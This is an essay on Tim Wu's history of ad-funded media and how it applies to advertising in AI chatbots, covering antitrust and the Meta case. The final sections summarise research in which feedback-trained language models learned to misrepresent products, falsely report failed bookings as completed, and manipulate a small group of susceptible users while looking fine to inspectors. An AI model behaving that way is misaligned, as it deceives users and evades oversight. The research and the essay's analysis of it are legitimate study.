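# Tim Wu's "The Attention Merchants" and advertising in AI chatbots

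## What the book argues: the sale of attention from 1833 to 2016

*The Attention Merchants* (2016), by the American legal scholar Tim Wu, is a history of the business model in which a company gives people cheap or free content and sells their attention to advertisers. It covers the period from a one-cent New York newspaper in 1833 to Google, Facebook and the smartphone. Since 2023, writers on artificial intelligence have used the book to forecast what advertising will do to chatbots.

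Wu teaches at Columbia Law School and coined the term "net neutrality", the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. He also advised the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection, where he worked on its antitrust investigation of Google. In *Tim Wu on Ads' Battle for Your Attention*, an interview with Hayes, he recalled his frustration that regulators there had supply and demand curves for ordinary purchases but nothing comparable for a business that collects attention and resells it.

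Wu calls such a business an attention merchant. In Columbia Law School's *Paying (for) Attention* he defined the term as "anyone whose business is attracting human attention to resell for profit", and counted ad-funded television channels, social media sites and many celebrities as examples. Every attention merchant offers the public something alluring or useful for little or no money, then charges advertisers for access to the crowd. In *Mother Nature Is Brought to You By* (2016), a newspaper essay, Wu wrote that an ordinary business sells a product, while attention merchants "sell people to advertisers". By this definition, neither a newspaper funded by subscriptions nor Netflix as it was in 2016 is an attention merchant. Wu sometimes uses the term loosely. When asked to name the ultimate attention merchant, he picked Hitler's propaganda ministry, which had no advertisers to sell to. The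 book covers propaganda at length, but as a source of techniques.

### The New York Sun

Benjamin Day, a 23-year-old printer who needed work for his press, started the New York Sun in September 1833. The city's other papers cost six cents. Readers usually bought them by the year for ten to twelve dollars, which was more than most skilled workers earned in a week, according to a Macmillan textbook. Few people read them. The leading paper, the Morning Courier and New York Enquirer, had a circulation of 2,600 in a city of 300,000, according to the book's figures as reported in Rupp's review, *The Attention Merchants* (2016).

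Day charged one cent, which was less than a copy cost him to produce. He had to make up the loss from advertisers, who would pay only for a large readership. To attract one, he needed different stories from those in the six-cent papers, which served merchants and politicians. The first issue of the Sun, as Bunk describes it, included murders in Ohio and Virginia, a prison riot, a fire, and a young man who took laudanum after a lover broke his heart. By the end of the week, Day had hired an unemployed printer to sit in the courts early each morning and write up the police cases, and boys were selling the paper in the street.

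The Sun's sales grew quickly, reaching 5,000 copies within four months, 10,000 within a year and 19,000 in two years, according to New York Review of Books figures quoted in ArtsJournal's *The Birth Of America's Penny Press*. Rupp gives almost the same total, 19,360, but over three years. Either way, the Sun was selling about seven times as many copies as the Courier had.

Newspapers had carried advertisements before, but Wu said in a talk at Harvard that Day's contribution was "to see his readers not as his consumers, but as his product" (Shorenstein Center, *Tim Wu*, 2016). When an interviewer asked whether the Sun was the first newspaper subsidized by advertising, Wu answered only "As far as I know" (Lopatto, *Tim Wu on advertising, Donald Trump, and Google's central tragedy*, 2016).

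The Sun is also Wu's first example of how the model affects content. Rivals copied the formula, one specializing in sport and another in crime, and Day responded with a made-up series claiming that the world's largest telescope had found giant trees and winged man-bats on the moon. Wu told the broadcaster WPR that Day never retracted the series, and concluded that a business that depends on attracting people is nearly always in a race to the bottom.

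### From posters to the phone

Posters extended the sale of attention from newspapers to the street. In the 1860s, images seven feet high, many of half-naked women, covered the walls of Paris, according to the Financial Times' *The Attention Merchants by Tim Wu*. Readers of the Sun got stories in exchange for looking at advertisements, but pedestrians had not agreed to look at the posters and got nothing in return.

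Patent medicines, the dubious cures that druggists and travelling salesmen sold before drug regulation, gave rise to a class of professional persuaders. The seller of one called Snake Oil promoted it at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, and Claude Hopkins, who had preached in Baptist churches as a teenager, wrote copy for others. Wu dates the first large-scale harvesting of attention to the years from the 1890s through the 1920s. In a passage quoted by Mal Warwick on Books, he calls advertising the "conversion engine" that turned attention into an industrial commodity. *Tim Wu, The Attention Merchants* (Aronson, 2017) lists three techniques from the book that agencies had by the 1920s and that have lasted: creating a desire for products nobody had missed, branding, and targeting particular groups, women first of all. Britain's wartime recruiting campaign of 1914 had helped by convincing businesses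 that mass persuasion worked.

Radio let broadcasters sell advertisers the attention of people at home, at an hour the broadcaster chose. The breakthrough was *Amos 'n' Andy*, a comedy serial that NBC broadcast nationally from 1929 with the toothpaste brand Pepsodent as sponsor. SuperSummary, a study guide to the book, gives an estimate of 40 million listeners a night. Broadcasters could not count listeners the way publishers counted copies sold, so they needed another way to measure their audience. The Audimeter of 1936 did this by recording what a household's set was tuned to.

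Network television drew a larger and more uniform audience than any before it. Wu puts the combined audience of CBS and NBC in the 1950s at roughly 100 million people every night, and that of *I Love Lucy* alone at 70 million. He calls this period "peak attention". Later attention merchants had to find attention that television had not captured, or divide the audience more finely. Wu described to Lopatto how the audience was divided: Pepsi marketed separately to African Americans in the 1940s and 1950s, marketers sorted Americans by postal code in the 1970s, and the web let advertisers target individuals.

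Online companies were hesitant about advertising at first. *Buying Our Time* (strategy+business, 2017) repeats the book's anecdote about AOL, the leading online service of the 1990s, where the head of advertising showed an early banner to his chief executive, Steve Case. Case objected that the ads were "in a place where members will see them". That hesitation did not last, and sites such as BuzzFeed learned by experiment which emotions make people click on an item and share it. Facebook went further into private life than any broadcaster had. People came to see what their friends posted, and advertisers learned who their admirers were each time someone pressed a "like" button. Wu remarked that anyone who meets friends in a quiet café is now "basically stealing from the attention industries". The phone then let advertisers reach people in the minutes between other activities.

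Google instead sold advertisers access to people in a particular state of mind. Wu pointed out that someone who types "life insurance" into a search box is certainly thinking about it, while someone watching television probably isn't. Advertisers pay to reach the searcher during the decision. A search engine can therefore earn a lot from a very short visit, which a television network cannot.

### Lurid content, new territory and revolt

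Wu draws three general claims from this history. One is that competition for attention favours whatever is most outrageous, and that the winner takes nearly everything. Yet in his television chapters he describes something closer to the opposite. In the late 1950s any network that scheduled a programme against *I Love Lucy* lost money, and the contest became, in his words at Harvard, "a race to the absolute middle". CBS cancelled *See It Now*, Edward R. Murrow's investigative programme, because its ratings were too low.

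Scandal and blandness do share a cause. An advertiser pays for the size of an audience regardless of how much each member values the programme, so a show that a few people love earns less than one that many people will tolerate. Which kind of content results seems to depend on the market. Dozens of penny papers or websites can compete to be the most sensational, whereas three networks that share a national audience have more to lose by offending part of it. Wu does not state this condition as a rule, and without it the claim is hard to test, since both scandal and blandness would confirm it. His book also includes a notable counterexample in Oprah Winfrey, who began with shock interviews and then grew rich by being trustworthy. As Rupp relates, she recommended things she liked, did not sell the recommendations, and charged top prices for the commercials around them.

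Wu also argues that advertising grows until something stops it, spreading into places and hours that people had thought of as their own. The New York Times' *'The Attention Merchants' Dissects the Battle for Clicks and Eyeballs* (2016) quotes the question he asks about each generation of merchants: "just how far will he go to get his harvest?" By the end of the 1950s, broadcasters "owned" the dinner hour. By 2016, there were advertisements in public schools, in the backs of taxis and on hotel key cards, and King County in Washington State was offering sponsors the naming rights to trails, benches and trees, as Wu reported in *Mother Nature Is Brought to You By*. He concludes in the book that the most pressing question about the attention merchant is not how he should conduct business "but where and when".

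The public, meanwhile, revolts from time to time. Wu's cases differ a good deal in what they achieved:

- Parisians grew so tired of posters that around 1900 the authorities confined them to certain areas, and restrictions remain in force.
- Anger at patent medicines, some of them lethal, helped to bring about the US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. The Roosevelt administration pushed for a stronger law in the 1930s, and industry lobbyists managed to weaken both.
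- The head of Zenith, an electronics company, thought that commercials had ruined radio and had his engineers build a remote control for television. It looked like a gun, and the viewer shot the advertisement with it.
- The counterculture of the 1960s rejected consumerism altogether. Advertisers adopted its style, and Pepsi sold cola to a "Pepsi Generation".
- In the 2010s people installed ad blockers, which Apple admitted to its phones, and cancelled cable subscriptions in favour of Netflix and HBO.

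Wu told Lopatto that the earlier revolts tended to end in legislation, which has hardly happened in the last fifty years. Advertisers have learned to join a rebellion until it dissolves. In Wu's view, even the remote control eventually helped them, because channel surfing puts people in a distracted state that suits advertising. He still thinks revolts matter as a way of policing a bargain, and says they do change its terms.

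They also change the form of advertising. When people avoid advertisements, advertisers look for captive audiences or make the selling harder to see. In 2016 Wu expected a lucrative market in what he called subtle influence, such as over which products Amazon recommends or which groceries a connected refrigerator orders. In the radio interview behind Michigan Public's *How Free Web Content Traps People In An Abyss Of Ads* (2016), he imagined a case in which nobody sees an advertisement: a phone learns when its owner drinks coffee and, at the right moment, suggests a nearby café that has paid the phone's maker.

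Wu sees a longer cycle behind the revolts. In a passage that Hayes quotes, he writes that people greet each new medium as "a sacred and blessed realm that ought to be free from commercial intrusion". The medium then becomes merely useful, and later decays as the darker side of its business model becomes clear. Early radio and the early web both fit this pattern.

### Google's warning and Google's turn

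Later writers rely most on the example of Google, because its founders described the danger of advertising before they had a business. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page were doctoral students at Stanford with a prototype search engine. They presented it in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which included a short appendix, "Advertising and Mixed Motives", on how the commercial search engines of the day made money.

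Brin and Page began with a search for "cellular phone" on their prototype, which ranked pages largely by PageRank, a measure of a page's importance based on the links that lead to it. The first result was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. A search engine that took money for phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. For this kind of reason, and because of the record of older media, Brin and Page expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They cited Ben Bagdikian's *The Media Monopoly* on the older media, so their warning already rested partly on history.

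The rest of the appendix is about how the bias would operate. OpenText, a rival, had reportedly sold companies the top places for particular searches, which caused an uproar, and it ceased to be a viable search engine. Brin and Page thought the market would tolerate less blatant methods. A search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and lower those of their competitors, and this would be very difficult to detect because even experts find search engines hard to evaluate. A search engine could also profit from poor results. Brin and Page had noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when somebody searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search. A better engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary and might have lost the revenue from it. In general, they reasoned, the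 better the search engine, the fewer advertisements people need to find what they want. They concluded that it was crucial to have a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm".

The appendix consists of two paragraphs about incentives. It is milder than Wu suggests in his talks, where he calls it a manifesto and a tirade and credits it to Page alone. It describes paid placement in the results as "much more insidious than advertising", because a user cannot tell who deserves a place and who has bought one.

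AdWords, which Google introduced in 2000, stayed on the better side of that distinction. It showed text advertisements that matched the words of a search and were separate from the results. Wu says Google had been losing money and had no other plan, and its founders believed they had found a kind of advertising that improved the product. He thinks they were right at first. In his Harvard talk, as reported in Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Tim Wu*, he recalled that most searches brought up no advertisements, and that the ones that did appear were useful.

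After Google went public and promised investors rising revenue, Wu says, it had to put more and more of its engineering talent into better advertisements, and it "increasingly blurred the line" between those and the ordinary results. He adds that Google Maps had begun to list Uber among its travel options. At Harvard he said only that there was a growing question about why Maps shows what it shows. On the radio he went further, describing Google as turning into a service "where the highest bidder gets the best results".

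Some of these charges are stronger than others. Anyone can check the charge about Google's advertising labels by comparing them from one year to the next. The Uber example is suggestive because it shows a commercial option inside a useful answer, but Wu does not establish that Uber paid to be there. His explanation also depends as much on the promise of growth as on advertising itself. In his account, the founders thought they could run just a few advertisements, but the commitment to shareholders made a few insufficient.

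### Wu's remedy

Wu does not want to abolish advertising, which tells people about new products and lower prices. A viewer who sits through commercials to watch football for free has made a deal that may be fair. He objects most when there is no deal, as with ads shown to a taxi passenger who has already paid for the ride. At Harvard, he said that the law calls "non-consensual things reaching you" battery. In Penguin Random House's *Tim Wu*, he supports local rules on billboards and noise but would limit federal law to truth in advertising.

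The book has no chapter of policy proposals. Wu explained that such chapters are usually "pathetic" after two centuries of narrative, and that attention is very hard to regulate well. He writes, in a passage that Columbia Magazine printed as *Excerpt* (2016), that any zoning of commercial life will have to be "mostly an act of will on the part of the individual".

"We need to suck it up and pay for more stuff", Wu told the Harvard audience, and he blamed the state of the web partly on readers who insist that everything be free. He argued that a service with paying users serves their interests better, while an ad-funded one must also serve advertisers. He also argued that paid media can be more varied, because a few hundred thousand subscribers may keep something going that would never draw enough viewers to interest an advertiser. He cited television, where by his figure half the revenue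 no longer came from advertising, and he thought the programmes had improved as a result. He suggested that Google offer a version without advertisements or tracking for a dollar a month, which he said he would certainly buy.

Wu concedes that free content reaches more people. Rupp makes the point more strongly, noting that the six-cent newspaper reached fewer than one in a hundred New Yorkers.

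## After the book: objections to the history, and attention as a price

Reviewers enjoyed the book's storytelling but had more doubts about its choice of examples. Publishers Weekly found it lively "if sometimes overwrought". The Canadian magazine Maclean's, in *A caustic, illuminating history of advertising from Columbia law professor Tim Wu*, called the account "selective". Its reviewer noted that BuzzFeed, which Wu despises, had invested in long political journalism, while Netflix, which he admires, was making Adam Sandler films.

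Both examples are fair. In the first, advertising paid for serious work, and the second shows that subscribers don't always pay for anything better. Wu was following one business model, which explains why subscription media appear in the book mainly as a means of escape. But a history that follows only ad-funded companies cannot show how much of their behaviour comes from the advertising. That would require comparing them with companies that had the same audience but a different source of money.

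Wu's history of the industry's methods doesn't refute the economic case for advertising. Ciaran Driver (2018), reviewing the book for Times Higher Education, listed the usual defences, among them that advertising informs people, signals quality and creates competition. He thinks most of them can be refuted, and he welcomed Wu's history as a different line of attack. Wu himself accepts the defence that advertising informs people. Andrew Lindner compared the book with Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, which gave a similar warning about manipulation and sold more than a million copies after 1957.

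### Who paid for newspapers before advertisers did

The historian John Nerone challenged the standard story of the New York Sun long before Wu retold it. In *The Mythology of the Penny Press* (1987), he argued that historians had portrayed changes at a few atypical city papers as a revolution, while most American newspapers changed slowly and stayed loyal to a party. If Nerone is right, the Sun is still an early example of the business Wu describes, but it is weak evidence of how advertising affected the press as a whole.

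For *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) collected the declared politics of English-language, general-interest dailies in 152 American cities from 1870 to 1920. In 1870, nearly four decades after the Sun's first issue, 89 percent of these papers still declared an allegiance to a party. By 1920, 62 percent called themselves independent, or 40 percent excluding the "independent-Republican" and "independent-Democratic" papers. Independents' share of circulation rose from 26 to 73 percent.

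A newspaper can call itself independent and remain biased, so Gentzkow and colleagues also examined what the papers printed. They counted loaded words in scanned newspapers and divided by the count for "January", a neutral word, to allow for changes in the amount of text. "Slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as "January" in the 1850s and a thirtieth as often in the 1920s. They then compared coverage of two scandals involving Republican administrations. During the Crédit Mobilier bribery affair of the 1870s, many Republican papers left out the early news and later abused whoever had reported it. One wrote that the story was "invented by knaves but it is retailed by fools". Such abuse was gone from coverage of the Teapot Dome scandal in the 1920s. Party papers still suppressed stories, but by then most city readers could find them in an independent paper.

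Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change with a small model of an editor who holds a story that would hurt the paper's party. Printing it attracts *C* extra readers, each worth *a* in advertising and costing *c* in paper and ink. The story also has a political value *θ*, negative if it hurts the party, and the owner gains or loses *rθ* by running it. The editor prints when

*C(a − c) + rθ > 0*

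Suppose, with invented numbers, that the story would bring in 10,000 readers at a profit of half a cent each, or $50, and would cost the owner $40 in favours from a political party. The editor prints it. If weaker advertising cuts the profit to 0.3 cents a reader, the story brings in only $30 and the editor suppresses it. Cheaper production raises the profit per reader just as richer advertising does, and the real price of newsprint in 1910 was about a fifth of its 1870 level. So the timing alone can't separate the effect of advertising from that of cheap paper and growing cities.

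The economist Maria Petrova tried to isolate the effect of advertising. In *Newspapers and Parties* (2011), she found that places with higher advertising revenues were more likely to have independent newspapers. The working paper for that article, Petrova (2009), uses a directory that an advertising agency published for its clients, with 24,168 yearly entries on 7,319 newspapers between 1880 and 1885. For each city, Petrova divided the papers' advertising rates by their circulation to estimate what a reader was worth to an advertiser. She then compared papers within the same county, allowing for income, population and voting. A paper was 2.4 percentage points more likely to be independent where this value was one standard deviation higher. Petrova calculates that rising advertising rates account for 32 percent of the growth in independent papers from 1881 to 1886.

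Some third factor, such as a change in local taste, could have raised both advertising rates and the demand for independent news. Petrova therefore looked for something that changed the rates for reasons unrelated to politics, and used local regulations. In 1873 a patent medicine advertisement painted on a rock near Niagara Falls caused a scandal, and towns began to restrict outdoor advertising. Advertisers turned to newspapers, which made each reader worth more to them. Rules against handing out newspapers and handbills in the street had the opposite effect. Using only the differences that such rules produced among Massachusetts cities, Petrova estimates an increase of 44 to 73 percentage points. An effect that large, about twenty times the first estimate, is hard to believe, and she suspects that errors in the data explain much of the gap. The Massachusetts result is better evidence that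 advertising encouraged independence than of the size of the effect.

The data also show limits to the claim. County capitals had fewer independent papers than other towns in the same county, even though their advertising rates were higher, because officials there had printing contracts to give out. Brooklyn, for example, set aside up to $100,000 for four party papers to publish its laws. New papers were also more likely to be partisan if they were founded in a presidential election year. Among weeklies, about 90 percent of the sample, independent papers had smaller circulations than party papers, so some editors may have used advertising money to say what they liked to fewer people.

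These findings complicate Wu's history but don't overturn it. A party paper had to support its party's official decisions and keep out opposing views, and advertising gave some editors a way to refuse. Whether advertising improves a medium therefore depends partly on who would otherwise pay for it. The pressure to attract readers that led to stories about man-bats on the moon also discouraged papers from hiding a bribery scandal. But neither study measures dependence on advertisers, so both would count a paper as independent if it attacked both parties but never mentioned an advertiser's dangerous patent medicine.

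### Attention as a price

Wu returned to the subject as a lawyer. *Blind Spot* (Wu, 2019) argues that American competition law has trouble with companies that charge nothing. The law measures harm to consumers mostly in money, so when one free service buys another, as Facebook bought Instagram, officials see no price that could go up. Wu argues that users pay in time and attention, so a video site that goes from six minutes of advertisements an hour to nine, with nothing else changed, has raised its price by half.

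Wu applies the same idea to consumer protection, where he calls advertising aimed at a captive audience "attentional theft". Most of the later argument has been about competition and how to decide which services compete. Officials normally ask whether a single company controlling a group of products could profitably make a small, lasting price increase. If it could, the group is a market. If too many customers would switch to other products, the group is too small and has to include those products.

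Wu's version of the test raises the amount of advertising instead of the price. Auer (2022), in *Attention Markets*, quotes his example of a mobile-map monopolist that puts a five-second advertisement before the map for a year. If users put up with the delay, maps are a market of their own, but if they turn to streaming video or something else, the market is wider. The legal scholar John Newman proposed a similar test that also counts larger or more distracting advertisements. He has since surveyed the wider law of these markets, and in *Attention Capitalism* (Newman, 2026) he disputes the idea that technology made their growth inevitable.

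The test is hard to carry out. Adding five seconds of advertising is a large increase for a map that had none, but a modest one for a video that already began with twenty seconds. Auer's main objection is that the ordinary test starts from a competitive price, and nobody knows what the competitive amount of advertising is on a service that deals with both users and advertisers. Showing users more advertisements also gives advertisers more space to buy, which can lower what they pay for it. Auer adds that it is unclear what would count as a five percent fall in quality.

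Scott Wallsten, an economist who likes Wu's approach, raises another difficulty in the Technology Policy Institute's *Competition Analysis in the Attention Economy*. On a free service, time is both the price and the quantity. If people spend an hour a day on a site instead of half an hour, they may be paying more or getting more of something they enjoy. Using the amount of advertising as the price avoids part of this problem because the company sets it. Wallsten used one published experiment on video advertisements, whose design he could not check, to estimate that making an advertisement 10 percent longer reduced the share of viewers who finished it by about 1.4 percent. He points out that this estimate doesn't show whether the extra seconds annoyed viewers or told them something useful.

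### Meta in court

Wu had written that it was not too late to challenge Facebook's purchase of Instagram. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did so in 2020, and part of its case was that more advertising amounted to a higher price. The FTC (2025) told the court that the company, now called Meta, had tripled the number of advertisements shown to its US users "without material reduction in use".

In November 2025 the judge ruled for Meta. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) accepts that people would rather see fewer advertisements but finds the preference slight. When Facebook showed a small group of users no advertisements, they spent 7 percent more time on it. In Europe, where regulators require Meta to sell ad-free versions for €5.99 or €7.99 a month, fewer than one user in ten thousand had bought one. The judge also found that the apps had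 gained features and their advertisements had become more relevant, so an increase in advertisements did not prove that users were worse off.

The 7 percent figure has two opposite explanations. Users who hardly react to advertisements may hardly mind them, as the judge concluded, or they may have nowhere better to go, as the FTC argued. A separate study, *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2025), also found in two field experiments that Facebook and Instagram users respond little to the amount of advertising. It treats time as the cost of using a service, as Wu does, and concludes that Facebook competes with whatever else a person could do with that time, including YouTube, games and, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Time Based Competition Defines Digital Markets* (2026), even sleep. This is awkward for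 Wu, who wanted a tool to help officials find monopolies in attention, because measuring cost in time can make the market look so large that no company seems to monopolize it.

The judge reasoned that Meta had probably always shown as many advertisements as users would tolerate, and could add more only as the advertisements improved. This part of the ruling resembles Wu's claim that advertising grows until something stops it, except that the judge sees the growth as harmless. The FTC gave notice of appeal in January 2026. In its May brief, it argued that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not at the time of the trial, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

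### What each way of charging rewards

How much a company gains from holding people's attention depends on how it charges. When it sells advertisements by exposure, meaning that advertisers pay for each one shown,

*revenue = users × time per user × ads per unit of time × price per ad*

A hypothetical service has a million daily users who each stay for half an hour. It shows each user 20 advertisements an hour and earns half a cent per advertisement, so it shows 10 million advertisements and earns $50,000 a day. If people stay 10 percent longer and nothing else changes, it earns $55,000. If it instead shows 20 percent more advertisements an hour and people spend 2 percent less time there as a result, its revenue still rises to $58,800. The company can therefore gain a lot from adding advertisements if users react only weakly.

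A company can also give up some advertisements per minute to get users to spend more time in its app, as Meta did when it added Reels, its short videos, to Instagram. Users who had Reels spent almost 50 percent more time in the app than users who did not. Meta shows fewer advertisements among Reels and lost revenue on the change in the short term, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

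A search engine usually charges by the click:

*revenue = users × commercial queries per user × clicks per query × price per click*

A commercial query is one that an advertiser would pay to appear beside, such as "life insurance". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million users each make an average of 0.4 such queries a day, that one query in 20 leads to a click, and that a click costs the advertiser $2. The service gets 20,000 clicks and earns $40,000 a day. If users spend 10 percent longer reading the results, it still earns $40,000, unless the extra time leads them to make more commercial queries. With 10 percent more of those, it earns $44,000. In this calculation, time affects revenue only through the number of commercial queries.

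Selling clicks can still do harm. A company can raise clicks per query by making advertisements more relevant, but also by making them look like ordinary results or by leaving those results a little worse, as Brin and Page had warned. Companies that charge for exposure have reason to prolong a visit, and charging by the click gives them reason to influence where it leads. In practice, companies mix the two. Meta's auctions, for example, favour advertisements that people are likely to respond to.

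Wu's preferred remedy in 2016 was subscriptions, but a subscription company that runs no ads still has a reason to care about habit, because subscribers are worth more the longer they stay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service charges $20 a month. If 5 percent of its subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. If 4 percent leave, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and pays $500. The company therefore gains from anything that keeps people from cancelling, whether that is a better product or a cancellation page that is hard to find.

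A subscription service earns nothing from extra hours of use unless they make people more likely to keep subscribing. If each hour costs money to provide, its most profitable customer is one who pays every month and rarely uses it. A company that sells both subscriptions and advertisements also has an incentive to annoy people on the free version with advertisements, because that gives them more reason to pay.

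## The history applied to chatbots, 2023 to February 2026

Wu has written about AI himself, but advertising is not his main subject when he does. Lawfare reports that he describes *The Age of Extraction* (2025) as completing a trilogy with *The Master Switch* and *The Attention Merchants*. The book is about the power of platforms such as Amazon, Google and Facebook. In Columbia Magazine's *How Corporations Trap Us Inside ‘Convenience Cocoons’*, Wu defined extraction as the power to take more money and value from people than they would give up in a competitive market. The things he says a company can extract include data, attention and time.

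In Wu's account, the platforms served people at first. He told Columbia News, in *Can Economic Growth and Egalitarianism Become Balanced?* (2026), that Amazon was once a good place for small sellers to make money and that Google had almost no ads. He said this "flipped" in the 2010s, when the platforms had monopolies. Facebook broke most of its privacy promises and filled its site with ads, while Amazon kept raising its fees. *Explaining Age of Extraction* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's cut rose from 19 to 45 percent.

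This explanation differs from the one in the 2016 book, where Google got worse because it had promised investors more and more advertising revenue. Now the main cause is that users and sellers can't easily leave. If advertising alone spoils a service, an ad-funded chatbot will get worse even with plenty of rivals. If monopoly does the damage, strong rivals should restrain an ad-funded chatbot, and a chatbot without rivals could exploit its users with or without ads.

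Wu's remarks on AI fit the monopoly explanation better. He told Columbia Magazine that the ideal business today is a "convenience cocoon" that customers never need to leave, and that emotional attachment is a powerful way to keep them there. As platforms mature, he said, manipulating that attachment "becomes an obvious business strategy". He called it unethical to design an AI friend or lover to extract money or data, and thought new laws might eventually be needed. This criticism would apply to a monthly subscription to an artificial girlfriend as much as to an advertisement.

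### Who uses the book, and who argues alike

Few writers on chatbots cite *The Attention Merchants*, and those who cite it in related debates mostly use it as a history. *Attention is all they need* (2024), a paper on attention in humans and machines, cites Wu on the advertising model before discussing how platforms design for engagement. Newman lists the book as a history of advertising practices. *Big Tech is Like the Penny Press*, an April 2026 blog post with the book among its five sources, covers the history from Benjamin Day to recommendation algorithms but does not discuss chatbots.

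The Australian writer Tom Greenwell uses Wu's phrase without mentioning Wu in Arena's *How Sam Altman learned to stop worrying and love advertising*. He observes that the most powerful "attention merchants" were usually against advertising before they were for it. His examples are Brin and Page, with their 1998 warning, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, who once called advertising the price of an unremarkable product. Amazon took $69 billion from advertising in 2025. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, adds Reed Hastings of Netflix in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*. Hastings called advertising "exploitation" in 2020, and Netflix has since earned more than $1.5 billion a year from it. Wu had used Netflix in 2016 as an example of an escape from advertising.

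These reversals are a good reason to distrust a founder's stated dislike of ads. But they can't show how often such founders change course, because a list of reversals leaves out services like Wikipedia that never took advertising.

Others raised the same worry without drawing on Wu's book or using his phrase. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* raised it in November 2024, after Google had announced ads in its AI-written search summaries. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson used social media as her precedent in a June 2025 piece that TechCentral reprinted. Advertising had led Meta to keep people scrolling, she wrote, and might lead chatbot makers to flatter people more or ask personal questions to keep them talking. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders used Google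 as their precedent. They argued that a chatbot could sell more subtly than a page of links because it can answer a person's particular doubts, and cited a meta-analysis of 121 randomized trials in which AI was as good as humans, but no better, at changing attitudes and behaviour. A company can, however, put a chatbot in front of far more people than it could hire salespeople to talk to.

Simon is the most cautious of these writers. He arranges the possible ad formats from obvious to hidden. The most obvious is a separate, labelled box, followed by sponsored links among an answer's sources. In the most hidden format, a chatbot lists Lavazza first among coffee brands, or puts a Lavazza machine into a picture of a kitchen, because the company has paid. He thinks the hidden kind is less likely, since many countries ban it and users who found out would be furious.

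Search engines and chatbots also differ in a way that weakens the Google parallel. *If we use AI to make decisions for us*, a 2025 essay, points out that search advertising works because a results page offers options and the user picks one. Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky" button, which goes straight to the first result, shows no ads. A chatbot usually works more like that button, so its maker can put ads either around the answer or inside it.

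### How a model could learn to sell

In the older history, people chose to be sensational, as when an editor printed a story about man-bats. Daniel Barcay, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against manipulative design, argues that with AI nobody needs to make such a choice. In *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster* (2025), he imagines a 22-year-old who asks a chatbot how to impress at a job interview. It tells her to think first about her clothes. That may be sound advice, or the model may have learned that fashion retailers bring in more advertising money than career counsellors do.

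The argument runs as follows. Developers train a chatbot partly by reinforcement: the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. If the score depends even slightly on purchases or time spent, training will favour whatever raises those numbers, including tactics that no engineer thought of. Suppose that

*score = quality + w × chance of a purchase*

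where *w* is the weight the company gives to purchases. With invented numbers, an answer about practising interview questions has a quality of 0.90 and a 2 percent chance of leading to a purchase. An answer about clothes has a quality of 0.85 and a 10 percent chance. If *w* is zero, the practice answer wins. Once *w* exceeds 0.625, the clothes answer wins, and the model drifts towards clothes although nobody wrote a rule about them. A company can also get this result without putting purchases into the score, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one whose users buy more.

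The motive would come from competition for advertisers. Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, expects that if ads in ChatGPT perform worse than Google's or Meta's, its maker, OpenAI, will have to change the chatbot until its ads perform better.

Two experiments bear on the argument's middle step, that a reward can produce a tactic nobody asked for. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Llama and Qwen, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, played by another model, chose between pairs of pitches. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning pitches and, in one variant, on the customers' reasons as well. After training that included the reasons, Llama's pitches beat the untrained model's about 56 percent of the time, and real people preferred them at nearly the same rate. The share of pitches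 that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, even though El and Zou had instructed the model to be truthful.

That is a small increase, and the other results are uneven. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, but its sales barely rose. When the task was to write engaging social media posts, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, while Llama's fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Optimizing for an audience evidently makes models less honest in some cases but not all.

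The other experiment produced much more extreme behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a version of Llama on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the tool for booking a ticket failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot about habits such as drug use, and some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from hints in their background and encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the originals. Filtering bad conversations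 out of the training data with a second model helped in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and described them to the model in ways that revealed their weaknesses. They acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic, but argue that a few such users among real ones would be enough. Neither experiment involved advertising, and neither is evidence that any company has trained a chatbot to increase ad revenue. The experiments do support Barcay's claim that the harm could happen without anyone intending it. The 2 percent result is a particular problem for oversight, because an inspector who tried the chatbot as an ordinary user would probably find nothing wrong.

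### Selling intentions

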